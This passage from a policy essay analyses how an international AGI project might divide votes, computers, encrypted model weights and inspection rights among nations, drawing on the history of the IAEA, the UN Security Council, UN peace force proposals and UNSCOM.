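The IAEA reserves seats on its Board for the countries that lead in nuclear technology because its founders thought it could not work without those countries. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the argument from 1955 onwards. Most of the twelve governments that drafted the Statute agreed that the main contributors of technology and nuclear material should have guaranteed seats. India's delegate warned that a Board dominated by a few industrialised countries would create "a colonial situation". India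 then received one of the reserved seats as the most advanced country in South Asia.

The incumbents in effect reappoint themselves, and by 1969 the United States was calling them "11 de facto permanent members". Such members now hold 13 of the 35 seats. These 13 could block the budget, which needs two-thirds of the votes, but they include the United States, Russia and China and seldom act together.

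The Board can act much more easily because its simple majority is calculated only from votes for and against. The three resolutions on Iran won 20, 19 and 23 votes. All three would have failed if the Statute had required two-thirds of the whole Board, or 24 governors, but would have passed easily if it had required two-thirds of those voting, because so many governors abstained. Whether absent or abstaining members count towards the total can therefore matter as much as the threshold.

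The Board's membership has been very hard to change, except when a powerful state wanted a seat. In 1977 five African and Asian countries asked for more elected seats for their regions, where states waited more than nine years on average for a turn. The regions still did not have those seats in 1984, when China joined the agency. The Board recommended adding a reserved seat for China "unanimously and even without any discussion", and China took it the same year, six years before the necessary amendment came into force.

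In 1999 the General Conference approved enlarging the Board to 43 seats. Two-thirds of the member states must accept the change, and by 2025 only 68 of the required 120 had done so. Eight of the 68 accepted it after 2017. At that rate the remaining 52 acceptances would take more than half a century, even if no new members joined and raised the target further. The share of members with a seat has fallen from 38% in 1957 to about 19%.

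Twelve members cannot stand for election because candidates must belong to one of eight regional groups, and these countries have no group. A group can refuse to admit a country. Kazakhstan tried for about thirty years to join one and succeeded only after announcing in 2025 that it would run against the Philippines for a seat the Far East group had expected to fill by agreement.

Equal voting did not protect the weaker members either. In 1961 the General Conference, where every state has one vote, approved extra Board seats for Africa and the Middle East and for Latin America, but at the same session it failed to elect an African candidate. Britain then suggested inviting two African countries to attend Board meetings without a vote. A few governors called this "second-class membership".

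Posner and Sykes think the main problem with international voting is intellectual, because it is hard to design a rule that is efficient and also protects minorities. They suggest quadratic voting, in which members spend a budget on votes and the amount spent rises with the square of the number cast, so three votes on one question use nine times as much of the budget as one. A state could then save its budget for the decisions that threatened it most. The idea is ingenious, but the IAEA's history suggests that politics matters at least as much as design. Its Board settled China's seat at one meeting but argued about the other seats for 22 years under the same amendment procedure.

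An AI authority that reserved seats for the leading AI countries would keep the states whose cooperation it needed most. It would also have to decide whether "leading" means having the best models, the most chips or the most researchers. In 1988, an IAEA working group tried six formulas for sharing out seats, using factors such as population, nuclear power capacity and financial contributions, and concluded that no single factor was enough.

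### The Security Council veto

A Security Council decision on anything except procedure needs votes from nine of the fifteen members and no veto from a permanent member. Forethought's survey explains this as a compromise between the permanent members, who insisted on the veto, and the other states, which insisted on more than a simple majority.

If every member of the UN Security Council votes yes or no, there are 848 possible winning coalitions. Each permanent member's vote is essential to all of them, while each elected member's is essential to only 84. By Banzhaf's measure, a permanent seat is worth about ten elected ones. In practice the gap may be wider, because a permanent member can block a decision alone, while an elected member needs six others.

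The veto lets its holders enforce rules on other countries while blocking enforcement against themselves. The UN Charter requires a Security Council member involved in a dispute to abstain from votes that recommend a peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine.

The best defence of the veto is that a nuclear power keeps its weapons even if it loses a vote. If nine countries could order a war against Russia or the United States, they would have to choose between fighting it and ignoring their own decision. This is a strong reason to let the great powers block the use of force, but a weaker one to let them block investigations, public findings or the suspension of technical help. Baruch wanted to abolish the veto over every punishment for atomic violations, which was probably too much to ask.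 An AI authority could allow a veto on force and decide everything else by majority vote. The great powers might still refuse to join, but they would have to explain why they could not accept majority decisions even on lesser measures such as publishing a report.

### Who would control Intelsat for AGI?

Under Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project, votes would be based on share ownership. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale.

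The other shareholders have at most 48% of the votes. Ordinary decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Its Banzhaf index for these decisions would be 100%, and every other member's would be zero. Major decisions need two-thirds, so the United States could block any of them alone. These include choosing the limits on what the AI may obey, releasing a model, amending the treaty and enforcing it.

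If all shares carried votes, the United States and the other founders would together hold 67% of the vote, just over two-thirds. But companies may buy shares without getting votes, and it is unclear whether countries in good standing would vote, because the draft treaty promises influence only to members. If only shares with votes count, the American position changes a great deal.

| Shares that vote | Total | American share of the votes | Extra shares the US needs for two-thirds |
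| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All except the 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 77.6% | None |

In the third case, the United States holds 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, which gives it a two-thirds majority by itself. This would happen if companies bought all 23% of the shares. It could also happen on the first day, because the project would sell those shares in stages and nobody can vote unsold shares. The United States can act alone whenever there are 78 or fewer voting shares.

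MacAskill's condition that two-thirds of the founders must also agree would prevent this. The United States would need six of the nine founders, including itself, so any four of the others, such as the four from the chip industry, could block it.

This condition appears only in the note's description of the plan. The draft treaty in its appendix requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions and does not mention the founders' agreement. This is probably an oversight, but a treaty binds governments to its text. If a president wanted the AI to take orders from the White House, the United States could use its 67.5% of the votes to approve that change under the draft treaty, even if every other member objected. It could also amend the treaty to make the change permanent.

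The Banzhaf index shows how much depends on the missing sentence. With 67.5% of the votes and no founders' condition, the United States has all the power over major decisions. With the condition, a winning coalition is the United States plus at least five other founders. There are 93 such coalitions. The United States is critical in all of them, and each other founder in 35, so the American index is

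93 ÷ (93 + 8 × 35) ≈ 25%.

Each of the others has about 9%. This probably overstates their independence, since most rely on American military protection. The United States would also remain the only member that could block a major decision alone. That is reassuring when the decision is to release a dangerous model, but it would let the United States block enforcement of the treaty against itself.

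### Why the votes are fixed

MacAskill and Hadshar want each country's voting weight fixed in advance because AGI could make populations grow extremely fast. Forethought's note on world government mentions digital citizens and children born from artificial wombs and raised by robots. If votes were proportional to population, the country that grew fastest could take over. If a country with 1% of all citizens doubled its population every month while the others stayed the same size, it would have a majority after seven months. Penrose's rule would slow this, since a hundredfold increase in people would bring only ten times as many votes, but it would not remove the incentive to grow.

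Votes weighted by wealth would have a similar weakness, because the country with the best AI might soon have most of the world's income. With fixed weights, countries gain no votes from either kind of growth.

However, fixed weights become less fair as the world changes, and these would start out unequal. Americans make up about 45% of the nine founding countries' population, but their government would have 78% of the founders' votes. Penrose's rule would give it roughly a quarter. If digital minds later deserved a vote, fixed weights might leave most of the population without one. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the weights could become very disproportionate, and propose making the whole arrangement temporary. But members would start negotiating its replacement with their old votes. The United States could reject any amendment that reduced its share, and the IAEA's experience suggests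 that even states with much less to lose are slow to give up seats.

### Can a check bind the state that agreed to it?

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a bargain in which other countries influence a small number of decisions and the United States runs the project from day to day. This arrangement makes Washington more likely to agree.

Ordinary decisions can settle major ones in advance. With a simple majority, the United States could presumably appoint the head of security, set the budget for safety tests and decide which results the partners saw. By the time the partners voted on releasing a model, they might be relying entirely on information from American appointees. Somebody also has to decide which questions are major. At the IAEA, a simple majority of the Board can add to the list of questions that need a two-thirds majority. The draft AGI treaty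 has no rule for settling disputes over which questions are major, and if those disputes counted as ordinary business, the United States could settle them all.

A strong state might still accept a check that later binds it, because the politicians who agree to a treaty are often not the ones it will restrain. A president who expects to lose the next election may want foreign partners to have some control over what a successor can do with superintelligence. Members of Congress may want protection from any president. The United States could therefore accept the founders' condition even though it would obstruct an American leader who wanted to become a dictator.

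A vote would restrain such a leader only if he obeyed it or somebody could make him. Half of the project's computers would be on American territory, under American guard. The partners could win every vote and still lose control of the project, so MacAskill also wants them to hold some of the keys.

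## Dividing physical control of plants, computers, keys and armed force

A member that holds the plants, computers or soldiers can ignore a vote, so designers of international authorities have tried since 1946 to divide control of these resources. They want any member that breaks the rules to be left with too little to dominate the others, or with equipment it cannot use alone.

### Spreading the dangerous plants

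*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a proposal by American experts for an Atomic Development Authority, addressed the risk that a government might seize the plants on its soil. It called for a charter with principles for locating plants and stockpiles so that a "strategic balance" would exist among nations. A seizure would then be "a clear signal of warlike intent", and other countries could respond, alone or together.

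If five countries each host a fifth of the plants, a government that seizes the plants on its territory gets 20% of the total, and the other four hosts still have 80%. Even if those four quarrel, each can match the seizer by taking over its own plants. They would also have time to act, because the experts expected a seizer to need a year or more. Countries that hosted no plants would have to hope that one of the hosts took their side.

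This balance would have taken years to reach. At the start, the large plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos were in the United States. The experts told their American readers that such facilities would stay there throughout the transition, so that if the plan broke down the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". This reassured Washington but alarmed Moscow. The experts left the timetable to negotiation because they thought the order of the steps might decide whether nations accepted the plan but would not affect whether it could work. That seems too optimistic, because a country that hosts all the plants keeps its monopoly if it withdraws before others are built abroad.

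### An army that no country could take over

In *World Peace through World Law* (1958), the American lawyer Grenville Clark and the Harvard law professor Louis Sohn proposed amending the UN Charter so that every country would disarm over ten years and only a UN peace force would have weapons. If one country gained control of that force, no other army would exist to oppose it. Clark and Sohn also wanted to abolish the Security Council and its veto. Baratta's *The Clark-Sohn Plan* calls their proposal a minimalist plan of world government.

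Clark and Sohn therefore tried to prevent large states from controlling the force. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), part of a study for the US disarmament agency, gives the limits from their 1960 edition. No country's nationals could make up more than 3% of the force. The twelve most populous countries, including China, the Soviet Union, Japan and Italy, could not host any of its bases, and their nationals could not serve in its top command. The main bases would be on easily defended islands or peninsulas.

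Under the 3% limit, a majority of the soldiers would have to come from at least 17 countries, so no government could take over the force just by giving orders to its own citizens. The bases are the weaker part of the plan. Sohn later suggested seven islands as bases, including Iceland, Malta, Cyprus and Zanzibar. By early 1964, Greek and Turkish Cypriots were fighting each other and revolutionaries had overthrown the government of Zanzibar. The 1965 article objects that the plan would make militarily important regions unimportant and vice versa, with no evidence that this could be done.

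*Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) adapts the plan and drops the ban on bases in large countries. It divides the world into 11 to 20 regions, each with between 5% and 10% of the troops, weapons stocks and arms factories, so whoever seized everything in one region would get at most a tenth of the total. It raises the limit on each nationality's share of the force to 5%, but applies it separately to the army, navy and air force and to the officers of each. No unit of more than a hundred people could be all one nationality.

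The proposed full-time force would have between 600,000 and 1.2 million members. Its proposers estimate that 800,000 soldiers would cost about $150 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the world spent on its armed forces in 2018. But even the largest version would be smaller than China's present army of about two million, and it would have no nuclear weapons. It would be strong enough only if countries had disarmed, and a government that had hidden a few warheads might still defy it.

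The regional shares do not apply while the force is in action, and the national quotas do not apply in an "extreme emergency" that the General Assembly declares. Such exceptions are probably unavoidable, since an army can hardly fight from twenty places at once. Because of them, a faction that wanted to concentrate the force would try to have it deployed.

In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), the economist Thomas Schelling doubted that anyone would find an ideal strategy for such a force, noting that it was hard enough to find one for the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union. He added that NATO could not openly plan for some contingencies because they were too politically sensitive. An international force would constantly face this difficulty because its most likely opponents would be its own members. It would need plans for invading them, and its staff would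 include their citizens. The 1965 article also cites Schelling's point that whoever settled the force's strategy would have great influence over world politics; quotas and scattered bases do not reduce this influence.

Schelling also suggested stationing the force inside the larger industrial countries, the opposite of what Clark and Sohn wanted. Troops already in a country could occupy an arms factory within hours, but the host could surround them. Troops on Malta would first have to get past the defences of the country they were sent to. Lincoln Bloomfield's *Foreword* to the 1963 journal issue that carried Schelling's essay lists location among the "possibly decisive" questions, because it exposes a force to control or seizure by individual nations. Schelling's choice seems better against a country that rearms in secret but worse against one that is ready to fight. A host may also be able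 to remove the force without fighting. In May 1967 Egypt told the UN peacekeepers on its territory to leave, the Secretary-General complied, and Egypt and Israel were at war within three weeks.

Dispersal gives little protection against the force's own officers. In 1961 paratroopers of the French Foreign Legion, whose soldiers came from many countries, joined a revolt by French generals in Algiers. The Legion's senior officers were all French, as the 1965 article notes, so mixing nationalities in the ranks is little safeguard if the commanders agree with one another.

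Sohn proposed a committee of five or seven commanders, preferably all from small countries, to prevent what he called "Caesar worship". This is a form of *k-of-n control*, in which an action requires the agreement of at least k of n holders. If each of five commanders independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single commander. But a large country can bully small ones. If pressure on their home governments raised each commander's chance to 30%, the chance of a corrupt majority would be 16%, and a single commander with a 10% chance would be safer.

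Schelling left open whether a distrustful political authority might appoint generals who command on alternate days, as the Roman senate did during Hannibal's invasion. Under that arrangement, each general can act on his day without the other's agreement. According to the Greek historian Polybius, one of the two Roman generals used his day to attack at Cannae, and Hannibal destroyed the army.

No government has had to test any of these designs. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on principles for general disarmament in September 1961, including a UN peace force, but by Baratta's account the agreement was forgotten because of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's assassination and the Vietnam War.

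### Half of the computers

Forethought's proposed Intelsat for AGI would put half of its data centres in the United States and spread the rest among the other eight founding countries. This is partly to induce the United States to join, and partly because electricity is cheaper and its supply easier to expand there than in most of the other countries.

This division protects best against the members least likely to cheat. The United States would have half the computers, and the other eight founders would have about 6% each. If Canada seized its share, the other members would still have about fifteen times as many computers, but if the United States seized its half, the other eight together would have only as many as it did. The American share would have to fall to a third for the others to have twice as many.

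Dispersal is also less effective for computers than for uranium plants. A country with half of the plants can make half of the bombs, but a country with half of the computers can still run the whole AI system, with fewer copies at a time. The partners could do the same if they had the model weights at their own sites, but thieves would then have more sites to target, and Forethought concedes that more actors could make the project harder to secure. In principle, engineers could run part of each model in Texas and part in the Netherlands, so that neither site could run it alone. The system would be slow, because signals would have to cross the Atlantic for every word or so of output, and the Americans might eventually train a replacement for the missing part.

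Forethought therefore adds shut-off switches that the leaders of all nine founders could access, in case the United States takes full control of the data centres after AGI exists. A switch that sends a "stop" command would be useless then, because the Americans could cut the cable. A better design would let the chips run only while they keep receiving fresh permission, so cutting the cable would stop them too.

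The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix divides the computers but leaves out the switches and the split weights. It also places the second half of the computers "on the territory of a Founding Member country or countries". The United States is a founding member, so that wording would allow it to host all the computers. This is presumably a mistake, but the partners would have to correct it before signing.

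### Splitting a key among nine governments

Forethought also wants the project to encrypt the weights, if this is technically feasible, and give a part to each founder. Two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The usual way to do this is to encrypt the whole file with a single key, which is a very large number, and split the key by *secret sharing*, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Cutting the file itself into nine pieces would not work, because the project would need all nine, and losing one would ruin the model.

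The simplest case needs two holders out of three. Say the key is 7. Somebody draws a straight line that starts at a height of 7 and has a random slope, for instance

y = 7 + 3x,

and gives the holders its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. A holder with only one point learns nothing, because lines through that point can start at any height. Two holders can draw the line and read off the 7. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1:

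y = key + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹.

If any six of nine founders are to be able to recover the key, the polynomial has degree five and each founder gets one point on it. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so five points leave every possible key equally likely. If three founders lose their points, the other six can still recover the key.

The keys would divide power differently from the votes. The United States would have 52% of the shares in the project but only one piece of the decryption key, the same as New Zealand, so six of its partners could decrypt a model that it wanted to keep locked. A US president might well refuse this and ask for a scheme that required the American piece plus any five others. Cryptographers can easily arrange that, but it would let the United States block every release alone.

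How many shares to require depends on which failure is worse. Suppose each of the nine holders has a 10% chance of being compromised, by theft, bribery or threats, and that these chances are independent. The probability that exactly six are compromised is

84 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9³ ≈ 0.00006,

where 84 is the number of ways to choose six holders from nine. Including seven, eight or nine hardly changes the result. Now suppose instead that all nine are honest, but that each has a 20% chance of refusing a justified request, perhaps because a government has just fallen or a minister is being stubborn.

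| Shares needed out of nine | Chance that enough holders are compromised | Chance that a justified release fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 61% | Less than 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 2% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 9% |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 26% |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 87% |

Six seems sensible for releasing a dangerous model, because a wrongful release is irreversible but a failed request can be made again. Five might be better if the project needed the model urgently, for instance to defend against an attack by another AI system.

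The same numbers look worse for the switches. If any founder can shut the system down alone, and each has a 10% chance of misusing its switch, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 61%.

A shutdown is easier to undo than a leak, but a founder could threaten a shutdown whenever it wanted a concession. Requiring three founders to agree would reduce the chance of misuse to 5%. If the United States seized its data centres under that rule, and each of the other eight founders had an 80% chance of acting, the chance that fewer than three would act is about 0.1%. Perhaps a single founder could order a pause of a day or two, and any three could extend it.

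These choices are harder to get right when chips need regular permission to keep running. If six of nine founders had to give permission each week, and each had the same 20% chance of failing to do so, the whole project would stop about once every twelve weeks. Requiring only four approvals would reduce accidental stoppages to about one every six years. But if the United States seized control of the project and approved its own continued use of the chips, six of the other eight founders would have to refuse permission to stop it.

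### When the holders are not independent

These reassuring figures for theft depend on the holders failing separately, which is unlikely for the nine countries in Forethought's plan. Suppose that the five English-speaking founders, which already share intelligence, always acted together, so that whoever compromised one got all five shares. A thief would then need only one more share from Germany, Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands. The chance of getting enough is

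0.1 × (1 − 0.9⁴) ≈ 3.4%,

more than 500 times the earlier estimate.

The split is supposed to prevent an American seizure, but the United States already holds one share. If the other eight holders were independent, it would get the five more shares it needed only about 0.04% of the time. If it could count on its four closest allies, it would succeed 34% of the time. The real risk may be even higher, because Germany, Japan and South Korea all rely on American troops for their defence, and a president could put pressure on all three in the same week.

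Key holders whose governments distrust one another can also share a weakness if they use the same equipment. For decades, more than a hundred countries bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it from 1970 and had it sell machines whose codes they could break. Nine founders with key-storage devices from one manufacturer would take a similar risk. They could buy from different manufacturers and write their own software, but each would then need enough skill to avoid introducing its own flaws.

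Adding holders can also make theft more likely, so the threshold has to rise with the membership. If the project grew to 18 members and any six shares still sufficed, the chance of theft would rise about a hundredfold, to 0.6%, assuming independence.

The most serious limit of a split key is that it protects the weights only while they are encrypted. Once six founders have allowed them to be decrypted, anyone with access can copy them, and no later vote can undo that. Computers also need the weights in readable form to run the model and throughout training. A founder that planned to defect would copy them before they were first encrypted. The project could prevent this only if the chips kept the weights encrypted everywhere outside the processor, both during and after training.

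### Chips whose rules need several signatures

In 2025 James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues described chips of roughly this kind, which they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A second processor sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, monitors the chip and enforces rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. Governments could update the rules through an agreed multilateral process. For instance, each chip could store the public keys of nine governments and accept a new rule only if six of them had digitally signed it.

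Requiring six founding governments to sign each rule has an advantage over secret sharing, because they never have to combine shares into a complete key in one place, where somebody could steal it. Their signatures approve only that rule, and the next one needs six new signatures. If they cannot agree on a new rule, the old one stays in force, so they would need to agree early on how strict the default should be.

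A dispute in 2025 suggests why other countries would not accept one country's signature alone. That July, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips could be tracked and switched off remotely. Nvidia said they could not, and argued the following month that kill switches would help hackers. Requiring several signatures would address China's concern only if China were one of the signatories and could check for itself that the chips contained no other switch. Under Forethought's plan, China would not be a founder, so it would have little reason to buy the chips. Nvidia's objection applies to any design, since a flaw in the mechanism could let an attacker stop every chip at once.

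The host of a data centre can also attack the chips directly, with as much time and laboratory equipment as it likes. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company presented TEE.fail, an attack on the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD server processors. With physical access to the machine and a device that cost less than $1,000 to build, they extracted secret keys and could forge the proofs of security on which Nvidia's protected computing relies. Designers can make enclosures that are much harder to open than an ordinary server, but no one has shown that one would withstand a determined government, and millions of existing chips have no such enclosure.

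Locks of this kind mainly delay a host that has seized a site. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, but Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine might have got round the codes eventually, but it negotiated instead, and the last warheads left in 1996. A delay would help the partners in an AI project less if the host already had a readable copy of the model, because the host could run that copy on unprotected chips. The partners would then have to rely on any other leverage they had, such as their own half of the computers or the supply of chipmaking machines.

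## Inspection: who watches, who is watched and who can object

The partners in a joint project can respond to a seizure only if they know about it, and a ban works only if somebody notices violations, so both need inspectors. But inspectors have power over the people they watch, even if they can only write reports. They learn secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. Whoever writes their rules decides what counts as a violation, and governments that want a war can use the inspectors' findings to justify one.

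A state can protect itself by limiting what inspectors see or by challenging what they conclude. Limits on access also help states that cheat, whereas the main drawback of a right to challenge findings is delay, so one might expect treaties to grant that right broadly.

### Access, burden and recourse

In 2026 a team at Apart Research's Global South AI Safety Hackathon coded 128 arms control agreements from an Uppsala University database on three dimensions. *Access* is the authority to see and inspect, *burden* is the weight of reporting and compliance, and *recourse* is an inspected state's ability to challenge a finding. Access and burden rose almost together, while recourse lagged behind both.

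Agreements between two parties had more inspection and heavier obligations than agreements among many states, which offered more consultation but weaker powers to inspect. The team therefore worried that an "IAEA for AI" would give most countries a complaints procedure, while the few with the most computing power kept the right to inspect and to define compliance.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) was a hackathon project, and its main correlation, between access and burden, is weaker evidence than it looks. The two are bound to rise together to some extent, because one state's right to inspect is another's duty to admit inspectors. Treaties without any oversight, nearly 40% of the paper's 128 agreements, probably exaggerate the link. If these scored zero on both measures, and the rest averaged 5 on each with a standard deviation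 of 1 and no correlation among the rest, the correlation across all 128 would still be about 0.91. The lag in recourse is more informative, since the definitions don't require it.

The coding also misses forms of recourse that aren't written into any treaty. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. If the Americans had abused their access, Moscow could have retaliated in Utah. Most countries that the IAEA inspects lack this recourse because they have no inspectors of their own to send.

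Arrangements like the one at Votkinsk are normal between two countries but less common in larger groups. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) counts who does the checking in 99 verification mechanisms from the same database.

| | Bilateral agreements | Multilateral agreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanisms | 61 | 38 |
| States check each other | 95% | 53% |
| An international body checks | 5% | 47% |

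International bodies also run nine of the thirteen mechanisms for investigating suspected violations. Governments seem to want a neutral inspector most when an inspection amounts to an accusation.

The intrusiveness of a treaty is also hard to measure. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) gave 31 agreements scores out of 100, and the US-Soviet START I treaty scored highest, with 59. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, got 19. The Antarctic Treaty got only 17, although it lets any of its leading members inspect any Antarctic station at any time. Because it ranks these two treaties in that order, the index is not much help in deciding how an AI treaty should work.

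### Does unequal inspection drive states away?

Coding can show that an inspection clause exists but not who is subject to it. The hackathon team cites the NPT, which looks mild by a count of its mechanisms but exempts the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers from inspection. The team argues that such a bargain is unstable as well as unfair, because it leads excluded states to believe they will be safer with the weapon than with the treaty. India refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 and more in 1998, and in 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to trade with it anyway.

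India gained by refusing to join the NPT, but since it was never a member, it is a poor example of a state that inspection drove out. It also had other reasons to want a bomb. It lost a war to China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later. North Korea is the only country to have announced that it was leaving the treaty.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked fairly well despite its unequal rules. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Nine have them now. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. The treaty is not the only reason, because American protection also made bombs less necessary for countries like Germany and Japan. But an unfair rule can apparently last for half a century if most members gain more from their neighbours' restraint than they lose from the inequality.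 A Brazilian government, for example, may resent American nuclear weapons but still be glad that Argentina has none.

The hackathon team thinks that leaving an AI treaty would make even less sense, because no country can escape the effects of a system that nobody controls. This argument applies only to governments that expect such a disaster. A government that mainly expects AI to bring power and wealth would notice that refusal worked well for India.

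An AI treaty could avoid the NPT's worst inequality. The largest data centres are mostly in the United States and China, so a rule that applied above a certain size would burden the strongest countries most. But those two might exempt their own military sites. The NPT's five recognised nuclear powers already do something similar by letting the IAEA inspect only the civil plants they choose.

### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

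After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Iraq hid weapons from the inspectors and complained, with some truth, that they were spies.

UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites. At first, inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. According to sources cited in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999), the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in them to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. The messages had little to do with illegal weapons, and one inspector said UNSCOM had no interest in the "troop rotation policy" of an Iraqi army corps.

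US officials did not tell UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, or his Australian successor, Richard Butler. The CIA told their American deputy so that headquarters would not get in the way. Officials had considered the damage to arms control if anyone found out and decided the risk was worth taking. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the stations apart and should have noticed extra antennas. The US government would neither confirm nor deny it.

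Washington did confirm another operation, which UNSCOM had requested. The Americans helped UNSCOM listen to the radios that Iraqi security units used when they moved weapons out of the inspectors' way. Some of these units also guarded Saddam Hussein. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* describes how the United States gave UNSCOM the intercepts about weapons and kept the rest, which reportedly helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998. UNSCOM left the country just before the bombing and never went back. Its consent to the operation was no safeguard, because it could not control how the United States used the other intercepts.

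Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that in March 1999 a UN panel recommended that inspections become "if anything, more intrusive", but that the UN employ the inspectors itself wherever possible. That December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its chairman, Hans Blix, set out the new rules in a plan (United Nations, 2000).

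| Weakness of UNSCOM | UNMOVIC's rule | What it left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments lent and paid most of the staff | Most staff worked for the UN and could take no government's instructions | A government could still recruit an inspector secretly |
| Intelligence agencies learned from inspections | Intelligence could flow "one-way only", from governments to UNMOVIC | Governments could steer inspectors by choosing what to pass on |
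| Few outsiders oversaw the chairman | Sixteen commissioners met at least quarterly and advised on reports | The chairman could overrule their advice |

These reforms were sensible, but they did not persuade Iraq to admit inspectors. The British Iraq Inquiry explains in *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002* that Iraq rejected the resolution creating UNMOVIC because it did not define cooperation clearly or promise a definite end to sanctions. Iraq let UNMOVIC in only in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. In less than four months, UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections and found some missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. Blix asked for more time, but the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. Their own search found no such stocks either. Although UNMOVIC's rules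 could keep spies out of the inspectorate, they gave it no way to make a powerful government wait for its conclusions.

### Iran and the IAEA since the 2025 strikes

In 2025, Iran accused the IAEA of bias, saying that a critical report by Director General Rafael Grossi and the Board's finding of non-compliance had given Israel a pretext to attack. It also accused the agency of exposing Iranian sites and scientists to Israel.

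Iran has not produced convincing public evidence that information leaked from the agency. Israel hardly needed the agency to find the main enrichment plants, since an exiled opposition group had revealed Natanz in 2002 and Western governments had revealed Fordow in 2009. An inspector's knowledge of where the equipment stood inside the plants might have been more useful to a bomber, but Iran cannot check whether such details leaked.

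The charge of bias is partly right. Inspectors went to Turquzabad, one of the sites behind the non-compliance finding, after Israel's prime minister named it at the UN in 2018. Israel, an enemy of Iran, had helped choose where they looked, which UNMOVIC's one-way rule would also have allowed. But the tip doesn't account for the uranium in the samples. Grossi said during the bombing that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon, and Iran's foreign ministry replied that he had said so too late.

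Iran had little recourse. It could argue its case before the Board, where it lost the vote. Its inspection agreement lets either side take most disputes to arbitration. The agreement excludes the Board's findings on whether the agency can verify that nobody has diverted material to weapons, so Iran could not take the most important accusation to a tribunal. Refusing access was the strongest protest it had left. In June 2025 its parliament suspended cooperation unless the country's top security council approved each inspection, and the inspectors left in July. They later returned to some undamaged sites, but a September deal to restore wider access collapsed within about two months.

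A 14-point memorandum on ending the 2026 war again raised hopes of inspections. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports that Grossi said in June they would go ahead. But as of 19 November, the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power station, which the bombing had not damaged, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany said there was no technical reason not to visit the bombed sites. Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026) reports that Mohammad Eslami, who holds that post, ruled out inspections under threat while the agency refused to condemn the strikes. On 7 December he said the agency had no inspectors in Iran, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

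Iran was still a member of the NPT in early December. Its parliament had drafted several bills to leave and was waiting for a decision from the country's leaders, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

Iran understandably does not want to show inspectors what survived an air raid that might be repeated. But its refusal also prevents them from finding out what happened to its enriched uranium, which is their job. One remedy would be to protect inspected sites from attack. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear plants, and they exchange lists of them every January. The members of an AI treaty could likewise promise not to attack each other's declared data centres for as long as inspectors had access.

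### Challenge inspections and managed access

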